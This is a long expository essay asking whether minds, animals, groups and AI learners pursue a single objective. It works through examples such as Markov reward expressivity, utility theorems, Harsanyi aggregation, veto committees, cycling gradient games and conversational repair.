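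A 2009 experiment by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart shows how such a pattern can help people solve a problem. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a line and felt a touch on the finger when the cursor met a fixed object, the other person's cursor, or a "shadow" that followed the other person's cursor at a constant distance. Each had to click when they met the other person's cursor. The shadow moved exactly as that cursor did, so participants could not tell the two apart by movement alone.

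About two-thirds of the clicks were for the other person and less than a quarter for the shadow. But people were about as likely to click after touching the shadow as after touching the person. They clicked more often for the person because they met the person more often. When the two cursors met, both people felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting, but when someone met a shadow, the other person felt nothing and moved on.

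The pair therefore distinguished person from shadow even though neither individual seems to have done so. A model of one participant would not capture this unless it included how the partner responded. The result is weaker evidence about understanding in general, because the task was so simple. We could also model each participant as maximising a single reward for correct clicks. If people succeeded just as often with a recording of a partner, the interaction would explain nothing, which would undermine De Jaegher and Di Paolo's account.

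### Reasoning for exchange

The *argumentative theory of reasoning*, which Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), is a version of the functional claim. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but others can be wrong or dishonest, so listeners are cautious. When a listener doesn't fully trust a speaker, the speaker can offer reasons and the listener can judge whether they are good. Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to convince others and for evaluating others' arguments.

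This would explain why people look for reasons that support what they already think. The habit is a serious fault in someone trying to find the truth alone, but in a discussion it can divide the work efficiently, because each side finds the best case for its own view and looks for flaws in the other's.

The theory also predicts that people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tricked people into evaluating their own earlier arguments as if they were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to do so when their original answer was wrong.

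This is good evidence for the asymmetry, but weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved. For example, reasoning might have evolved to help individuals plan, and people might be lenient with their own arguments because checking them takes effort. The theory would be less plausible if people found their own mistakes as readily as other people's, or if discussion improved answers no more than the same amount of time spent thinking alone. Experiments on group reasoning provide direct evidence about the second possibility.

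The argumentative theory is compatible with single objectives at several levels. Each speaker may want only to persuade, and natural selection may have favoured ancestors who did so. But the theory challenges the assumption that individual reasoners must aim at accuracy, since two people who each want to win an argument may together reach the right answer.

Mark Dingemanse and colleagues go further in *Beyond Single-Mindedness* (2023). They propose making interaction the main unit of study and treating the isolated individual as the special case, whereas cognitive scientists usually study people one at a time and try to exclude the influence of others. They also suggest that interaction partly constitutes cognition, which is close to the constitutive claim, but researchers can adopt the method without accepting that idea. The method would have little point if combined models of separate individuals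 predicted how conversations unfold as well as models of the whole exchange did.

### Many agents in one mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the mind as a large collection of simple processes he called agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on other agents that start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks uses others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place, though none of the agents involved understands what a tower is.

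Agents can also conflict. Builder competes with Wrecker, whose goal is to knock the tower down, and both serve a larger agent, Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky suggested that a prolonged conflict among an agent's subordinates weakens that agent against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker keep conflicting, the child may stop playing and go to eat, without any agent having to calculate which activity would be best overall.

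Minsky's agents are mostly too simple to count as perspectives, and his theory is more a collection of suggestions than a model that makes precise predictions. Evidence that one general process performs the functions he divided among many agents would count against his theory. *Polyphonic Intelligence* (Shaw, 2026) states the architectural claim more exactly.

### Shaw's voices

In polyphonic music, several melodies sound at once and none is merely an accompaniment. Shaw uses *voice* for a partly independent process that keeps its own state and makes its own predictions. Voices may start from different assumptions or plan over different lengths of time. They do not have to agree, but the same evidence constrains them all, and each has some influence on the others. Shaw combines them in a *polyphonic free energy*:

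F_poly = Σ πₖFₖ + Σ λᵢⱼC(qᵢ, qⱼ)

Here Fₖ is the variational free energy of voice k, which measures how badly its beliefs fit the evidence and its model. Each voice has a weight πₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The second sum runs over every pair of voices. C measures how incompatible their beliefs qᵢ and qⱼ are, and λᵢⱼ sets how much that incompatibility matters.

In the wet lawn example, the correct probability of rain was 0.8. If one voice gives rain a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, their free energies are 0.693 and 1.525, and with equal weights the first sum is 1.109. If rain would have wet the road but a sprinkler would not, the voices predict a wet road with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If C is the squared difference between these predictions and λ is 1, the second sum is 0.36 and the total is 1.469.

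If the second voice also gave rain a probability of 0.8, the total would fall to its minimum, 0.693. So in this example the voices minimise the total by agreeing completely. Voices can remain different at the minimum if they have different models of the world, or if each can represent only one explanation at a time. They may also remain different because they started in different places.

*Bounded influence*, a limit on how much or how little weight each voice can have, also prevents voices from losing all influence. In one of Shaw's update rules, every voice has a running score that falls when its free energy is high, and older evidence gradually counts for less. An exponential formula turns the scores into weights. If the two voices kept their original free energies and each score retained 90% of its value at every step, this formula could reduce the second voice's weight to about 0.02%.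 Shaw then mixes these weights with an equal split between the voices. If the equal split makes up a fifth of the mixture, the second voice keeps a weight of about 10% and can regain influence if the evidence changes.

Shaw judges the whole arrangement by its *viability* rather than by whether it is optimal. A viable system stays coherent, responds to its constraints and can keep adapting. It also keeps within limits, such as on energy use. Shaw suggests that a system should become more decisive as it approaches such a limit and more exploratory when it is safe. For example, a walker can consider two theories about where the path is while hours of daylight remain, but needs to act on one at dusk.

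Shaw built two small demonstrations. In the first, four voices tried to explain data that had two good explanations, and both survived. In the second, voices with different planning horizons and different assumptions about a moving ball jointly controlled a paddle. When the ball suddenly reversed direction, the voices' weights shifted gradually and none fell to zero.

These demonstrations show that the method can run, which is all Shaw claims. They do not show that it works better than a single model, and the limits on the weights guarantee that no voice disappears. Blending the voices' proposed actions may also do more harm outside a paddle game. If one voice proposes steering left around a tree and another proposes right, the average of the two hits the tree. Dulberg and colleagues' experiment with separate drives is better evidence for many processes in one agent, because it included a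 comparison with a single network of about the same size. If single models recovered from sudden changes as well as polyphonic ones with the same computing power, there would be little practical reason to prefer Shaw's design.

### Whether polyphony escapes the single objective

Polyphonic free energy assigns one number to every combination of beliefs and weights, so it meets the definition of an objective. Shaw replies that it does not define a unique optimum to which the system must converge, but an objective can have several minima, as the error of a large neural network usually does. The paper's supplement more cautiously describes polyphony as a change in how a system organises inference while still aiming to minimise free energy, "rather than an alternative objective function".

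The weights come closer to being an exception to single-objective optimisation. For fixed beliefs, the weighted sum is lowest when the voice with the lowest free energy has all the weight. To prevent this collapse, Shaw uses a separate rule to set the weights, deliberately leaving the sum higher than it could be. The system formally has a global objective but does not minimise it with respect to the weights.

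The whole system might still minimise another quantity, perhaps one with an added penalty for unequal weights. So Shaw's model is clearly an alternative to the idea that a mind must settle on one explanation, but much less clearly an alternative to the idea that it has one objective.

### A plural future for machine intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the functional and architectural claims to the future of AI. They expect intelligence to grow more like a city, through many people and AI agents that cooperate, compete and check each other. They reject the idea that one mind will improve itself until it far exceeds all others. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give the copies different parts of the problem, and combine their results.

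Their main argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could help run a system of grain accounts without understanding its role in the economy.

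They also point to the dialogue between different viewpoints that appears inside some reasoning models, but they report that this dialogue increased when training rewarded the models only for accuracy. If so, optimising a single reward can produce multiple perspectives, and their presence is not evidence against single objectives.

The historical argument is suggestive, but machine intelligence may not develop the same way. People had to cooperate partly because no brain could grow much larger or copy its knowledge directly into another, and neither limit applies to software in the same way. The thesis is also hard to test if dialogue inside one model counts as social, because even a single system could then seem to confirm it. A fairer test would compare one system with a group of agents that used the same total computing power. It would be strong evidence against the thesis if the single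 system did at least as well on a wide range of hard problems without depending on internal dialogue.

### Disagreement that does not end

Evans and colleagues want AI institutions to include conflict and oversight, modelled on courts and constitutional checks. Whether the parties to such conflicts would eventually agree is a separate question. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same beliefs and values.

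If the axiom were true, a designer who wanted to give an AI system one objective for everybody could aim at whatever people would agree on under ideal conditions, even though they disagree now. Leibo and colleagues regard the axiom as optional, just as geometers can choose between different assumptions about parallel lines. They prefer to start from disagreement that may last indefinitely and ask how people can live together despite it.

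Leibo and colleagues observe that much cooperation does not depend on shared values. Drivers with different destinations follow the same traffic laws. Members of opposing parties can pass legislation together because they accept the legislature's procedures, and a person who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the process seems legitimate. Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which such rules and institutions are the stitches. They recommend AI systems that adapt to the norms of different communities, with authority over those systems spread among several centers.

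They accept that better information and discussion can resolve some disagreements, but argue that others come from incompatible values or ways of life. They want researchers to study whether people's views converge rather than assume that they do, and they cite evidence that some disputes persist even among people with more education, information and time to think. Findings that disputes over values reliably narrowed under those conditions would count against their view. But persistent disagreement cannot refute the axiom outright, because a defender can always say that conditions were not ideal enough.

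Leibo and colleagues still rely on one widely shared aim, which is to stop disagreements from destroying society. This aim works more like a limit than a ranking of outcomes, because it rules out civil war but people who accept it can go on disagreeing about which peaceful outcome is best.

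## Whether many perspectives can be rewritten as one objective

The need to avoid civil war limits what a society may do, but a defender of single objectives could try to include that limit in the objective by subtracting a very large penalty for war. Similar rewriting might work for an animal's competing drives or a group of people who disagree. Whether it does is partly a mathematical question, and economists and computer scientists have proved many results about it.

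### A reward for anything

If we place no limits on the reward, we can always describe behaviour as maximising a single objective. Suppose a man walks three times around his kitchen table every morning. We can define a reward that equals 1 whenever he does exactly what he was going to do anyway and 0 otherwise, so he gets the highest possible return. We could do the same if he hopped instead of walking.

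We can't use a reward of this kind to predict behaviour, because we have to know the behaviour before we can write the reward, and two rewards that fit all the behaviour seen so far can imply different behaviour in future. So the claim that a learner maximises a single objective has content only if we restrict which rewards count. We might require the reward to be much simpler than the behaviour, or to stay the same when the learner moves somewhere new. Another common restriction is to require a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the learner's current situation and action.

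Together, these restrictions rule out a lot. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments, but no single Markov reward that works in all of them.

Bowling and colleagues avoid the kitchen-table problem by starting from goals rather than behaviour. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of observations and actions, defined without reference to any particular environment. Psychologists have found many ways in which people depart from rational choice, but Bowling and colleagues reply that someone can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that we cannot infer a learner's goal from its behaviour alone.

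### From preferences to a number

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out when a single number can represent an agent's preferences. They considered preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The axioms are:

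- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into two lotteries never changes which one the agent prefers. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
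- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, then some lottery between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between a banana and a lottery that gives an apple with probability 0.7 and chocolate otherwise. We can give the apple a utility of 1, chocolate 0 and the banana 0.7. The agent should then give up a banana for a 0.8 chance of an apple, but not for a 0.6 chance. We could use a different scale, just as we can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating any utilities, so the theorem shows only that it acts as if it were optimising.

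As Bowling and colleagues point out, these four axioms are enough for a weak version of the reward hypothesis. We can treat the agent's whole history as the outcome and reward each step by how much it changes the history's utility. If the utility starts at 0 and is 2, 1 and 5 after the next three steps, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. But these rewards can depend on everything that has happened so far, so they are not Markov.

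Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step. Suppose a feast has a utility of 10 and a snack 4. If γ is 0.5 for an hour's wait, then the utility of waiting an hour for the feast must be 3 higher than that of waiting an hour for the snack. Because γ is never negative, the wait cannot reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

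### A limit on average risk

Goals with limits can break the independence axiom. Hamidi and Deacon argue that many of an animal's drives work as limits, because the body can survive only within certain ranges of temperature, acidity and so on. One of their examples is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". Suppose foraging yields 10 units of food at a risk of 0.2, staying at home yields no food and carries no risk, and the animal's average risk may not exceed 0.1.

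| Plan | Average food | Average risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forage | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Forage half the time | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The animal prefers always staying to always foraging, because always foraging breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed half-and-half with staying, always foraging becomes foraging half the time, which yields 5 units of food within the limit. Always staying is unchanged and yields nothing. The animal now prefers the plan that includes foraging, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for an artificial agent.

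No scalar reward can make foraging half the time the uniquely best plan. Suppose foraging earns an average reward of f and staying earns s. An animal that forages with probability p earns pf + (1 − p)s on average, so it should always forage if f is larger and never forage if s is larger. Foraging half the time is optimal only if f equals s, and then always foraging is equally good. Adding a penalty for risk doesn't change this. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food and 0.2 units of risk, staying brings neither, and the penalty for each unit of risk is c units of food. Foraging is then worth 10 − 0.2c and staying is worth 0. The animal should always forage if c is below 50 and never forage if c is above 50, and at exactly 50 every plan is equally good.

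The same limit violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. The animal prefers foraging half the time to staying, and staying to always foraging. But any mixture of half-time and full-time foraging makes it forage more than half the time, which exceeds the limit, so no mixture is exactly as good as staying.

A defender of independence can reply that the animal is inconsistent. Suppose it tosses a coin and gets heads, so it has to forage. Today's trip is exactly as dangerous as it would have been under the plan of always foraging, so it is hard to see how the coin made it acceptable. This reply is persuasive for one animal deciding about one trip, but less so for an engineer who sends out a thousand foraging robots and can tolerate losing a hundred, because the engineer has good reason to care about the average.

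### A different route home

Some goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward, even when nothing is random. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent passes through two states and has the same two actions available in each. Its task is to take a different action in each state, in either order. Similarly, a commuter who can travel by the river path or the high street might want to go home by a different route from the one she took to work.

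Suppose taking the river path earns a reward of *a* in the morning and *c* in the evening, while taking the high street earns *b* in the morning and *d* in the evening.

| Morning | Evening | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Street | a + d | Yes |
| Street | River | b + c | Yes |
| River | River | a + c | No |
| Street | Street | b + d | No |

The totals for the two acceptable days add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable days. If both acceptable days had higher totals than both unacceptable ones, these sums would differ, so no choice of the four rewards works. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor.

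The commuter's goal violates temporal γ-indifference. In the evening she prefers whichever route, the river path or the street, she did not take that morning, so the morning trip can reverse her preference.

What a Markov reward can express also depends on whether all acceptable behaviour must be equally good. Suppose she only wants to take the river path at least once a day. No Markov reward makes the three acceptable days equally good and better than the unacceptable one. If a + c, a + d and b + c are all equal, then a equals b and c equals d, so taking the street both ways (b + d) earns the same total. But a reward of 1 for each river trip ranks every acceptable day above the unacceptable one, with totals of 2, 1 and 1 compared with 0.

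Abel and colleagues found an efficient procedure that constructs a Markov reward for a given task or establishes that none exists. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, where each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable Markov reward. Such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The commuter's problem is therefore not a rare exception. But a random set of policies is an unusual goal, so we cannot infer from these results how many human or animal goals have the same problem.

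### Repairs and what they cost

We can fix the commuter's problem by including her morning route in the evening state. This splits the evening state into two, and a reward of 1 for switching routes then expresses her goal.

The same repair works for some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first number, its total is always 1. An agent that scores its options by subtracting more than twice the variance from the average should choose the opposite, so its state has to include the first number.

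A more general fix is to let the reward depend on the whole history. But with two possible observations and two actions at each step, there are more than a trillion possible 20-step histories, so a learner would rarely see the same one twice. Bowling and colleagues also note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward. Such a reward can also be defined to favour any behaviour, including walking around a kitchen table.

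Memory can also help the foraging animal, which could go out on alternate days instead of tossing a coin. A reward could give points for food and a heavy penalty for foraging two days in a row. But to write this reward, we must already know that the animal should forage half the time. The reward fits the animal's behaviour in one forest but doesn't capture its goal, because if the risk of a trip fell to 0.05, the original goal would allow the animal to forage every day, while the new reward would still penalise it for doing so.

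A different approach replaces the single number with a *lexicographic* ordering, which ranks options as a dictionary orders words. For example, it might compare cars by safety and consider speed only to break ties. Hausner (1953), whose work Bowling and colleagues cite, dropped the continuity axiom and obtained utilities with several dimensions.

Vamplew and colleagues claimed that some priorities, such as never giving up any safety for more speed, have no scalar equivalent. They are right when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a scalar objective gives safety a weight of 1,000 and speed a weight of 1. Losing 0.0005 units of safety to gain one unit of speed would then raise the total score, because the loss subtracts 0.5 and the gain adds 1. A larger weight on safety would rule out this trade but allow one with a smaller loss, and changing the probabilities can make the loss in expected safety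 as small as we like. If there were only a short list of options and no chance involved, a large enough weight would reproduce the safety-first choices exactly.

Few people probably have strictly lexicographic preferences. Someone who would not trade any safety for convenience would never cross a road to post a letter. A scalar objective with a very large weight on safety may therefore describe most cautious people better than a lexicographic ordering.

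### One utility function for a group

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group must have a single objective, which is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The preferences of each member and of the group must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The group must also satisfy the *Pareto condition*, which requires it to agree with its members whenever they are unanimous. For example, if every member is indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too.

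To see why, suppose a group consists of Ann and Bob. By the Pareto condition, the group's utility for an option can depend only on Ann's and Bob's utilities for it. Suppose the group's utility is 6 for an option that gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, 4 for an option that gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and 0 for an option that gives both of them 0.

A fair coin toss between the first two options gives Ann and Bob an average utility of 5 each. The group must value the toss at the average of 6 and 4, which is 5. By the Pareto condition, it must also assign 5 to any option that gives them 5 each for certain. The same reasoning applies to other mixtures, and the only formula that fits them all is 0.6 times Ann's utility plus 0.4 times Bob's.

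A group that meets Harsanyi's conditions can therefore rewrite its members' aims as one objective, though maximising a weighted sum can exclude a compromise. But the conditions are disputed. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal weights and there is one prize, which they value equally and cannot share. The weighted sum is the same whether Ann gets the prize, Bob gets it or they toss a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, as the economist Peter Diamond objected, but preferring it violates independence. Defenders of Harsanyi can include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome, much as we could include the commuter's morning route in the description of the evening. But with enough such additions, almost any group preference will fit the conditions.

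The theorem also assumes that members agree about probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, Bob is 90% sure that it won't, and each wants to choose where they go for dinner. If they toss a coin, each has a 50% chance of choosing. But if they agree that Ann will choose if it rains and Bob will choose if it stays dry, each is 90% sure of getting to choose, so both prefer this to the coin toss.

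No fixed weights make this agreement uniquely best. The group will let Ann choose when it rains only if her weight is at least as large as Bob's, and will let Bob choose when it is dry only if his is at least as large as hers. The weights must therefore be equal, and then the group doesn't care who chooses. We could let the weights depend on the weather, but the group would then give more weight to whoever had predicted better, much as Shaw's polyphonic model does with its voices. So a group that learns whom to trust may have no fixed weighting of its members' aims, even if every member has a fixed utility function.

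### Committees with vetoes

A group can also violate completeness by leaving some options unranked. In John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?*, for example, John and David share a pizza and change its topping only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

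John and David would both agree to swap from mushroom to pepperoni. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would also refuse each of these swaps in reverse. No utility function fits this pattern. If refusing to swap in either direction meant equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but the pair prefer pepperoni.

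John and David never accept a trade that makes either of them worse off, so nobody can lead them through a series of trades that does. Wentworth argued in an earlier essay that any system nobody can exploit in this way, such as a financial market, can be modelled as a committee like theirs, even if it has no utility function. He now thinks the argument was wrong, because the committee's members can do better by signing a contract.

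Suppose half the time the pair have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they agree in advance to accept both offers, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. David's average utility rises from 2 to 2.5, and John's rises from 1.5 to 2.

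If the offer of pepperoni were twice as common as the offer of anchovy, David would gain nothing on average by always accepting both. But if the two members agreed to let a coin toss decide whether he had to accept pepperoni, both members would gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that a committee has an incentive to sign such contracts until it has a complete set of preferences, at which point it behaves as a single utility maximiser. They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous and may fail if members expect different offers. It also requires agreements that members will keep, which a quarrelling family may be unable to make.

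*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes their conclusion with theorems about an agent that plans ahead. The agent may choose any plan unless, by its own incomplete preferences, another available plan is better. If John and David followed this rule, they would never plan to refuse both offers, because accepting both is better for each of them. They would get the benefit of a contract without having to rank mushroom and anchovy.

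The essay likens such an agent to a mule that cannot compare hay with water and arbitrarily sets off towards one of them. Once we see which way the mule is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but the mule still doesn't prefer one to the other. The essay also proves that, in some cases where the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, it will never behave as if its preferences were complete.

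The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A committee can miss improvements that every member would welcome if it judges each offer separately, but it can avoid this by planning ahead or signing contracts. Whether a committee that plans ahead has become a single agent is partly a matter of definition. While it carries out a plan, it may make the same choices as a single utility maximiser, and we might have to offer it a fresh choice between mushroom and anchovy to tell the difference.

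If we drop completeness, we can still represent preferences with numbers, but Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that we need a set of expected utilities instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another if the first scores higher on every utility in the set.

This approach has the awkward consequence that an animal can prefer a gamble to a certain option even though it prefers none of the gamble's possible results to that option. In the earlier example, an animal that cannot compare food with water prefers neither the orchard (10 units of food) nor the spring (10 units of water) to the meadow (4 units of each). But a coin toss between the orchard and the spring gives an average of 5 units of each, which scores higher than the meadow however we weight food and water, so the animal prefers the coin toss to the meadow.

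Under *negative dominance*, someone can prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Someone who gives up completeness may therefore have to give up independence or accept preferences between gambles that violate negative dominance.

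### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed a theory he calls *coalitional agency*. It models an intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents, which have their own goals and beliefs and cooperate under rules they have reason to accept.

A weighted sum may be a poor rule for such a coalition, because it gives members an incentive to lie. Suppose Ann would gain 3 from a picnic, Bob would gain 5 from a museum, and the group chooses whichever has the larger reported gain. Ann can get her picnic by claiming a gain of 6, and Bob can respond by claiming 20. The coalition could reduce such lying by giving each member a limited number of votes to cast across many decisions, so that exaggerating on one would leave fewer votes for the rest.

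Coalitional agency addresses how a group comes to have preferences at all, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves out. But it is a research programme rather than a finished theory, and it doesn't rule out a single objective, because a coalition whose members bargained successfully might settle on fixed weights and then behave as one utility maximiser.

### Learners that go round in circles

Even if each learner in a group improves its own objective, the group may not improve any common one. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, show this with a simple game. In its simplest version, one player controls a number x and tries to make xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make xy large. If both continuously follow their own gradients, x changes at a rate of −y and y changes at a rate of x:

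dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x

Suppose they start at x = 1 and y = 0. The second player raises y because x is positive. Once y is positive, the first player lowers x, and once x is negative, the second player lowers y. Their squared distance from the centre, x² + y², changes at a rate of 2x(−y) + 2y(x), which is always zero. They therefore move in a circle and return to their starting point.

The pair isn't descending any single function of x and y. Such a function would have to be lower after one lap than at the start, but x and y return to their original values, so it would be the same. If the players take separate steps with a learning rate of 0.1, they move about 0.5% further from the centre with each step and spiral outwards.

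Conflict alone doesn't cause the circling. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' games, one player uses x to minimise x² + y² and the other uses y to maximise it. Their interests are completely opposed, but together they descend a single function, x² − y², because neither player's move affects which way the other should go. Games in which all the players descend one function are called *potential games*, and most games are not of this kind.

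This problem arises in practice with *generative adversarial networks*, in which one neural network produces artificial data, such as images, and another is trained to distinguish this data from real data. Balduzzi and colleagues note that researchers who train such a pair have no single objective that measures the pair's progress.

An engineer could make both players minimise ½(x² + y²) instead. They would then go straight to the centre, where neither could do better by moving alone. But they would be following a different learning rule, so this doesn't show that the original pair was minimising the same function. A defender of single objectives could also add the number of laps completed to the description of the pair. Minus the distance travelled would then always fall, but it would also fall for any other pair that kept moving, so this objective is as uninformative as the reward for walking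 around a table.

### Whether to model the players or the process

A better reply is that each player still optimises. At every moment, the first player moves x in the direction that reduces xy fastest, given the current value of y. The single-objective model therefore describes how each player learns, but not what the players achieve. If they start one unit from the centre, xy swings between −0.5 and 0.5 and averages zero over each lap, so neither makes lasting progress.

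Realists about models think that some models describe how a system actually works, while others only fit its behaviour. A realist could argue that the interaction is the right thing to model, because the circle depends on both players. If y stayed fixed at 1, for example, x would keep falling. This supports De Jaegher and Di Paolo's view that an interaction can have a pattern of its own. But the two players' learning rules together predict the circle completely. So we have to model how the players affect each other, but we needn't suppose that the interaction has aims or understanding of its own.

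A pluralist about models would use whichever one suits the purpose. An engineer might need only one player's objective to adjust that player's learning rate, but needs both players' learning rules to predict whether the pair will converge. Pluralism is sensible as long as the models have to predict something new. Without that requirement, it would allow the kitchen-table reward as another useful perspective.

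*Pluralism about intelligence* is the separate claim that there are several kinds of intelligence with no common scale. Legg and Hutter's measure gives every agent one score by weighting its success in different environments. But whether a general learner scores higher than a chess program depends on the programming language used to set the weights. A pluralist would decline to choose the weights and say that neither agent is more intelligent overall. They could still say that one agent is more intelligent than another if it does better in every environment, so their ranking would be incomplete.

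Ngo has compared this disagreement to the difference between momentum, which has one exact definition that applies everywhere, and biological fitness, which depends on the organism and its surroundings. He suspects intelligence is more like fitness. If he is right, a single formula for intelligence might be useful in some settings without capturing everything we mean by the word.

### What the theorems leave to evidence

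The theorems show that the existence of a formula does not settle the dispute. If rewards can depend on anything, a reward can be found to fit any learner, so the single-objective model is true but rules nothing out. Requiring rewards to be Markov gives the model real content, but some coherent goals are then exceptions to it.

Experiments could test whether actual learners have such goals. For example, researchers could let an animal choose between a risky feeding place and a safe shelter, then add a gate that randomly keeps it in the shelter on half the days, whatever it chooses. If the animal chose the shelter when there was no gate but the feeding place when there was one, and hunger did not explain the change, that would be evidence that it was keeping its average risk below a limit. An animal that made the same choice in both conditions would be easier to model with a scalar reward.

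We also need to observe how people talk to find out which kind of game they play when they try to understand each other, since we can't determine this mathematically. Two speakers might reduce a shared measure of misunderstanding, as players in a potential game descend one function. Or each might keep changing what the other is trying to say, so that no fixed measure falls throughout the conversation.

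## Evidence from conversation

In experiments, the *addressee*, the person a speaker is talking to, usually understands better than an overhearer who hears every word without taking part. If understanding depended only on the information a listener receives, the two should understand equally well. But an addressee can ask about anything unclear, and a learner with a single objective would ask too, so the result is consistent with both sides of the dispute until we know what explains the addressee's advantage.

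### Common ground

*Common ground* is the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know they share. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground* gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. It isn't enough for each of them to expect the meeting. If Ken didn't know that Maggy expected it, he might stay at home in case she didn't come. If he did know, but she didn't know that he knew, she might stay at home instead. Such conditions could be added forever, so the entry replaces them with one statement that refers to itself: Ken and Maggy both believe that they each expect to meet at noon, and that this whole statement is true.

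In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that all collective action builds on common ground, which people have to update moment by moment. An older view of reference gave the addressee a much smaller role. In *Changing Ideas about Reference*, Clark and Bangerter (2004) illustrate this view with the philosopher John Searle's account, in which a speaker refers to a dog by producing a phrase such as "the dog she had with her", intending to pick out the dog for the addressee.

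In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) use the term "literary model" for the view that a speaker refers to something alone, as if writing to a distant reader. In their alternative, the speaker presents a phrase and the addressee accepts it by saying "okay", nodding, or letting the conversation continue. The two move on once both believe that the addressee has understood. In one exchange, a man says that a tree has "uh, uh", a woman supplies "tentworms", and he confirms it, so they made the reference together.

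### Repair

*Repair* is how speakers notice and fix misunderstandings. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied 48.5 hours of informal conversation between families and friends in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language. They counted 2,053 requests for repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. On average, three kinds of request made up 92% of the requests in each language.

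| Kind of request | Example | Average length in characters | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Huh?" | 3.7 | Repeat what was said |
| Asks about one part | "Who?" | 10.4 | Repeat or clarify that part |
| Offers an interpretation | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 | Confirm it |

Even the words are similar. *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* lists expressions of roughly the same form as "huh?" in 31 languages.

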